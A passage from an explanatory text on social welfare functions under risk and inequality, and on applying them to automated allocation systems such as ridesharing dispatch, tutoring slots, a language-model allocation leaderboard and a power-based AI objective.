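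Ex post functions avoid this but override what people want for themselves. One defence is that people's agreement about a gamble may reflect ignorance. For example, two people may both be indifferent between getting 2 each for certain and a coin toss that gives the winner 4 and the loser 0. We already know that one of them will lose the toss and would have preferred the certain 2. Fleurbaey thinks this person's informed preference deserves more respect than the preferences both have before the toss.

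Agreement is weaker still when people hold different beliefs. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a project would give A and B wellbeing of (20, −10) in one state and (−10, 20) in another. A gives the first state a 60% chance and B gives it 40%, so each expects a gain of 8. They agree on the project, but for conflicting reasons, because they disagree about which state is likelier. When beliefs differ in this way, even a utilitarian cannot in general satisfy both ex ante Pareto and expected utility theory. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber point out that the conflict remains if society follows only the weaker rule that an option is better when its result is better in every state.

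These examples make it hard to insist on full ex ante Pareto, but some ex post functions override people's shared preferences even when no inequality can arise. Suppose two people face a choice between a coin toss that leaves both at 16 or both at 4, and a certain 9.5 each. Both prefer the coin toss. The expected sum of square roots is lower for the coin toss, so ranking by that sum overrides their preference without making them more equal.

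### Compromises

Fleurbaey's solution, which came up earlier as a reply to Broome, is to average the equally distributed equivalents of the possible results. That gives the last coin toss 10 against 9.5, as both people want. It follows from three conditions:

- An option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every state of the world.
- If everyone is certain to share the same fate, an option that gives everyone more expected wellbeing is better.
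- If there is no risk, an option that is better for everyone is better.

A variance penalty applied ex post has this form because its score is an equally distributed equivalent, but a large λ violates the third condition. Rank-weighted functions do better because, when averaged over the possible results, they satisfy the whole Pareto principle if people keep the same order in every state, no matter how inequality-averse the function is. They can violate the principle only when that order might change.

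Fleurbaey's approach still ranks Diamond's first two options equally. But if a fair chance matters to B, Fleurbaey would count it in B's wellbeing, so the lists for the two options would then differ.

Suppose two people each have a half chance of dying. Under this approach, preventing the danger is most urgent if it is certain that exactly one will die, less urgent if their risks are independent, and, surprisingly, least urgent if they will live or die together. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that the certain death is more urgent to prevent than the independent risks. He suspects that people resist ranking the shared risk last because real catastrophes also threaten later generations, whom the function should count separately. Someone who thinks that losing everyone at once is especially bad will still reject that ranking.

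A more serious difficulty is that people who face no risk can affect the ranking. Say B has already died after a life at wellbeing 2, and A can either have 2 for certain or toss a coin for 4.1 or 0.1. The coin toss is better for A and makes no difference to B. With λ = 0.1, the coin toss scores 1.95 and the certain option scores 2, so B's past life counts against a gamble that the only living person wants. Fleurbaey proves that if we keep the first condition above and let people who share a risk decide whenever nobody else is affected or at risk, only weighted sums of wellbeing remain.

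*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) examines how a welfare function can ignore the dead within Fleurbaey's approach. To do so, the function must be either utilitarian or of a special multiplicative kind. The multiplicative kind allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's wellbeing stays within certain limits, so the designer has to know the range in advance, as with the variance penalty.

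Another compromise takes a weighted average of the ex ante and ex post scores. With equal weights, the three options in Diamond's example score 0.5 − 0.25λ, 0.5 − 0.125λ and 0.5. This ranks a fair coin above favouring A, and a shared fate above both, which many people will find intuitive. Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin developed a general version of this idea. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures have the drawbacks of both approaches, since they can approve a change that is sure to be worse and can override unanimous preferences.

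### When people differ in their tolerance for risk

So far, we have measured how good a gamble is for each person by its expected wellbeing. But people differ in how much risk they will accept. Harsanyi's premises do not easily accommodate this if we also require impartiality between people at the same levels of wellbeing. Everyone's utility must then depend on wellbeing in the same way, so everyone must have the same attitude to risks in wellbeing, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find incredible.

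The difficulty also affects Atkinson's parallel between inequality and risk, because the certainty equivalent depends on a person's risk aversion. Suppose two people have incomes of 16 and 4, and each considers swapping an equal chance of either income for a certain one. The person whose risk aversion matches η = 1 would accept as little as 8, and the person whose risk aversion matches η = 2 would accept as little as 6.4.

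Eden (2020) proposes using everyone's answers as the new incomes and repeating the question. In this example, the first round replaces the incomes 16 and 4 with 8 and 6.4. We then ask both people what they would accept instead of an equal chance of 8 or 6.4. The first says about 7.16 and the second 7.11. After another round, both answers are about 7.13, and Eden interprets the limit as the equally distributed equivalent of the original incomes.

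This avoids picking one person's attitude to risk, and the result always lies between the answers people first gave. But it still bases inequality aversion on people's caution about their own prospects. If everyone became more willing to gamble, the same gap between rich and poor would be judged less bad, even though the poor person had never agreed to a bet.

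## Using these functions in automated allocation

A designer can use a welfare function as an automated system's objective or as a test of its allocations. When the function is the objective, the system predicts how well off each person would be under each possible allocation, uses the function to score the predictions, and picks the allocation with the highest score. When the function is a test, someone uses it to score allocations that the system chose by other criteria.

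### Adding fairness to a system that maximises a total

Many allocation systems, including some for ridesharing, maximise a total. The software estimates how much each available trip would be worth to each driver in the long run, and a central program chooses the set of trips with the highest total value. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, propose a way to make such a system fairer without retraining it. Their framework, GIFF, replaces each estimate with

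(1 − β) × the person's own gain + β × the resulting change in fairness

where β runs from 0 to 1. The measure of fairness can be α-fairness (the Atkinson function, with α in place of η), the negative of the variance, a generalised Gini function or the lowest level.

Checking every combination of actions would take too long, so GIFF calculates each change in fairness as if only one person's level changed. Kumar and Yeoh prove that for all four measures, these separate changes never add up to more than the true change, provided that nobody loses and the estimated gains are accurate. For α-fairness, they add up to exactly the true change, because the function sums a separate score for each person. For the variance, the true change is larger by 2/n² times the sum of the products of every pair of people's gains.

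GIFF therefore never overstates an improvement in fairness, but it can badly understate one. Suppose two people are both at 10, and the system can give each of them 2 more units. Giving both people the units would keep the variance at 0. But GIFF evaluates each gain separately, as a move from (10, 10) to (12, 10), which raises the variance to 1, so it counts the two gains as adding 2 to the variance. If β is above two thirds and the system is allowed to leave the units unused, it will leave them unused, although using them would make both people better off and keep them equal.

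The meaning of β also depends on group size. When inequality is measured by the variance, the objective is a total minus a penalty, which corresponds to λ = β/[(1 − β)n] for *n* people. At β = 0.5, λ is 0.5 for two people and 0.001 for a thousand, so keeping β fixed as the group grows weakens the penalty.

Kumar and Yeoh simulated 1,000 vehicles serving real morning rush-hour requests in Manhattan. GIFF evened out the number of trips per driver with less loss of service than an earlier method designed for ridesharing. One variant of the earlier method, which counted only improvements in fairness, eventually made drivers' trips more unequal than making no adjustment. When both methods counted only improvements in fairness, they did about equally well for passengers.

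Kumar and Yeoh also used GIFF to assign households to one of four services for preventing homelessness, and compared groups' predicted rates of returning to homelessness. They grouped the households in 38 ways, such as by race or family size, and GIFF could cut the Gini coefficient of these rates by 60% for nine in ten groupings. But the Gini coefficient can mislead when it measures inequality in a burden. If two groups' rates rise from 10% and 20% to 20% and 30%, the coefficient falls by 40%, though both groups are worse off. Kumar and Yeoh therefore also track how much the overall rate rises.

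In Kumar and Yeoh's last experiment, four software agents compete for one job over 100 steps, and each handover loses one step's earnings. If one agent keeps the job, it earns 100 and the others earn nothing. If they swap constantly, the total is 50. The best equal plan has a few long turns and gives each agent 24. Any gain raises the score under an α-fair or Gini function, so no agent would hand over the job, even at β = 1. GIFF needs another term, weighted by δ (delta), that lowers an action's score if fairness would improve more when another agent took it. With this term, GIFF came close to the best equal plan at some settings, which Kumar and Yeoh found by trying many combinations of β and δ. A δ of about 0.1 worked well with α-fairness, but the term made little difference with the Gini function until δ reached about 0.3, so a designer would need to repeat the search for each new problem.

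### Learning who benefits while allocating

GIFF's guarantee assumes that people's gains are known in advance. Pardeshi and colleagues study a system that must estimate them as it allocates. Suppose a school district has a few tutoring slots each day. The system sets each pupil's chance of getting a slot, draws lots, observes how much the chosen pupils gain and updates its estimates.

The welfare function applies to expected benefits, so this is an ex ante approach. Pardeshi and colleagues reject the ex post alternative because every pupil without a slot would be at 0 that day, and an Atkinson function with η of 1 or more gives all such days the same value. They add that a pupil's expected benefit is also the average benefit over many days. This second argument works well for tutoring but poorly for organ transplants, because a patient who loses one draw may not live to enter another.

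Once the system has data showing that A gains 2 from a slot and B gains 1, each welfare function leads it to divide one slot a day between them in the same proportions as the 12 units.

Until then, the system estimates each pupil's benefit optimistically, near the top of the range that fits the results so far. The estimate is therefore especially high for a pupil with few results. Under the utilitarian function, this raises the pupil's chance of a slot, which helps the system learn. Under maximin, it lowers that chance, because maximin gives fewer slots to people who seem to benefit more. A rule intended to protect the worst off can therefore disadvantage people on whom the system has little data.

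Pardeshi and colleagues measure the welfare the system loses by not knowing the best chances from the start. With *k* slots a day for *n* pupils over *T* days, the total loss grows roughly as √(nkT), and no method can do much better in the worst case. The average daily loss is therefore about half as large over a period four times as long. The guarantee covers only welfare functions that never fall when someone gains, which excludes a variance penalty that violates the Pareto principle.

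In simulations with 50 people and up to 256,000 rounds, losses grew as predicted for all three families of function: weighted power means (the Atkinson family, with a weight for each person), Kolm–Pollak and Gini. Losses were generally highest when there were enough resources for an intermediate share of the population. They were close to zero for the power mean with η = 1, where the best chances don't depend on how much anyone benefits. This is a practical reason to use that value when benefits are hard to measure. The method also assumes that people's average benefits stay the same over time, which is doubtful for pupils who are learning.

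### A test of language models

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, use a score as a test. They had 20 large language models play the mayor of a small town, who assigns questions one at a time to 12 recipients. The recipients were smaller language models of unequal skill, and the questions came from tests of mathematics and of research across several documents. If a recipient failed, the mayor could try another. The score is

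(1 − Gini coefficient of tasks) × return on cost

where the return is the number of correct answers divided by a measure of the computing time they took. Shi and colleagues averaged the results over 63 sets of questions, so the scores below differ slightly from the product of the other two columns.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini of tasks | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
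| Rule: those with the highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), the lowest model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Two simple rules scored higher than every model, and only five models scored higher than random assignment. Shi and colleagues multiplied equality by return so that an allocator could not score well by neglecting one of them, but the efficiency rule neglected equality and still came second. This was possible because doubling one part of a product makes up for halving the other. Compared with random assignment, the efficiency rule cut equality by 69% but multiplied the return by 3.6, so the product rose.

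The score also combines two different lists. The average of a list times (1 − its Gini coefficient) is a rank-weighted welfare function, which rises whenever someone gains. Here, the Gini coefficient measures inequality in tasks, while the return measures efficiency in producing answers. Suppose one recipient has had 4 tasks and another has had 2, and the first gets one more while the return stays at 50. The score falls from 41.7 to 39.3, although one recipient has gained and neither has lost. If we used the average number of tasks instead of the return, the score would rise from 2.5 to 2.75.

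Treating a task as a benefit makes sense in the story because, under the mayor's instructions, whoever gets a task receives a commission even if they fail it. It is less plausible for real work, which also takes effort. If Leo finds each task twice as hard as Maya does, giving them equal numbers of tasks at equal pay leaves Leo worse off. People who need the answers also affect the score only through the return, so the score ignores how the benefit of those answers is distributed.

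Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, but the models are better described as favouring output over an equal spread of work, because if every task is an equal benefit to its recipient, the utilitarian sum is the same whoever gets it. The instructions asked the models to be fair and efficient without giving the formula, so a low score may reflect a different judgement about the right balance. A test of whether a model can apply a particular welfare function would need to include that function in the instructions.

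The models' choices also depended on details that should not matter. When Shi and colleagues limited how much nine of the models could write before choosing, eight distributed tasks more unequally under the strictest limit, but only five achieved a higher return. Threatening penalties for inequality, or promising rewards for equality, raised 1 − Gini by an average of 0.08. If an organisation lets a language model decide how to balance equality against output, rewording the instructions may therefore change that balance. All 20 models date from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

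### An objective based on people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system should aim to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They measure power, *I*, in bits. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of 8 outcomes has 3 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Options that a person can achieve only some of the time count for less. The system combines everyone's power at a given moment into

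P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ (xi) sets the inequality aversion.

This is a form of the Kolm–Pollak function. Since 2 equals e^(ln 2), each term 2^(−ξI) equals e^(−αI) with α = ξ ln 2, or about 0.69ξ. The Kolm–Pollak function adds up −e^(−αI), so both it and P rise when the sum in the formula falls, and they rank outcomes the same way. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, points out that aversion to absolute gaps in bits is the same as aversion to ratios in numbers of options. Written in terms of numbers of options, the formula is an Atkinson function with η = 1 + ξ.

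For example, suppose two people could have 4 options each, or one could have 16 and the other 2. The unequal outcome has more bits in total, 5 against 4. But with ξ = 1, the equal outcome is better because its sum of 2^(−I) is lower, at 0.5 against 0.5625.

Heitzig and Potham want to protect a person's last bit, the choice between two options. Losing it raises that person's term from 2^(−ξ) to 1. Suppose *k* other people also have one bit each. However much power they gain, their terms cannot fall below 0, so the sum can fall by at most k × 2^(−ξ). That is never enough to make up for the loss if

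k × 2^(−ξ) ≤ 1 − 2^(−ξ), or k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, the value used in the 2025 version, this protects a person against only one other. If two others each go from 2 options to 5, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4 even though the first person goes from 2 options to only 1. Protecting one person against 8 billion others with 2 options (one bit) each would require a ξ of about 33. People who already have many options have less to gain on this measure, so a ξ of about 3.3 would be enough if the others had 1,024 options each.

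How the system divides resources depends on how those resources turn into power. An equal split is best if each unit adds the same number of bits for everyone, or if each adds fewer than the last. An unequal split can be better if each unit adds more than the last. Suppose *m* units give a person m²/100 bits, and there are 12 units for two people. An equal split gives each person 0.36 bits, while giving everything to one person gives that person 1.44. The system chooses the split with the smaller sum. With ξ = 1, the sum is 1.56 for the equal split and 1.37 for the concentrated one, so the system gives everything to one person. With ξ = 3, the sums are 0.95 and 1.05, so it splits the units equally.

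The system also splits resources unequally when people differ in capacity. If A gains 2 bits from each unit and B gains 1, then with ξ = 1, A receives 4.3 of the 12 units and B receives 7.7, which leaves A exactly one bit ahead. If A gains 1 bit per unit and B only 0.01, B still receives 5.3 units. Those units give B about a twentieth of a bit, and losing them reduces A's options from 4,096 to about 104. So the function has a milder form of maximin's problem of giving too much to people who barely benefit.

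Adding a person to the list always lowers P, because it adds a positive term to the sum. The model avoids this problem by assuming a fixed set of people. If a designer instead removed people from the list when they died, each death would by itself raise the score. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems in population ethics when a system like this operates on a large scale.

Measuring power in this way also requires a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that listing small variations of one goal as separate goals makes anyone who can achieve them seem more powerful. Someone with many options may still have low wellbeing. In an experiment for the 2025 version, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment included only one person, so it did not test how the system trades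 one person's power against another's.

### Checks to run

A designer can find many of these problems by trying the system, or just its formula, on small examples:

1. *Change the units and keep every parameter the same.* The choices should not change. With a variance penalty or a Kolm–Pollak function, they can change unless the designer also rescales λ or α. GIFF can fail this check even with an Atkinson function, because it adds a total, which depends on the unit, to a measure of fairness that may not. Suppose two people have £16 and £4, and the system can give £3 to the first or £2 to the second. With η = 1, β = 0.9 and δ = 0, GIFF helps the second person if the amounts are in pounds (0.56 against 0.45) and the first if they are in pence (30.2 against 20.4).

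2. *Raise only the best-off person's level.* The score should never fall. The designer should try large gains as well as small ones, because a variance penalty can approve a small gain and reject a larger one. To test a whole system, the designer can offer it something that only the best-off person can use, and see whether it lets that go to waste.

3. *Add a person whom the choice does not affect, first at a low level and then at a high one.* A separable function will rank the options as before. If the ranking changes, as it can with rank weights or a variance penalty, the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable. The system's actual choices need checking too. Heitzig and Potham's system chooses partly at random, favouring options with higher scores, as a precaution against errors in its model. Take the choice between 4 options each and 16 and 2, with only the present counting and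 the strength of this preference set at 5, as in the 2025 experiment. The system picks the equal outcome 64% of the time. Adding a third person, who has 0 bits either way, reduces this to 55%. With a million such people, the choice would be close to a coin toss.

4. *Vary one recipient's capacity.* The designer can halve what one person gains from each unit, then halve it again, and see how that person's share changes. If an Atkinson function counts only wellbeing from the resource, the share should fall when η is below 1, stay the same at 1 and rise above 1. With rank weights, it may jump. The designer should decide in advance how little someone can gain before the system stops giving them more. For a language model, it is worth changing a recipient's skill separately from the description of that skill. In Shi and colleagues' test, the number of tasks that Grok 4 gave each recipient had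 a correlation of 0.88 with the recipient's initial profile and only 0.26 with its actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. Grok 4 might therefore have kept favouring a recipient whose skill had fallen, as long as the profile stayed the same.
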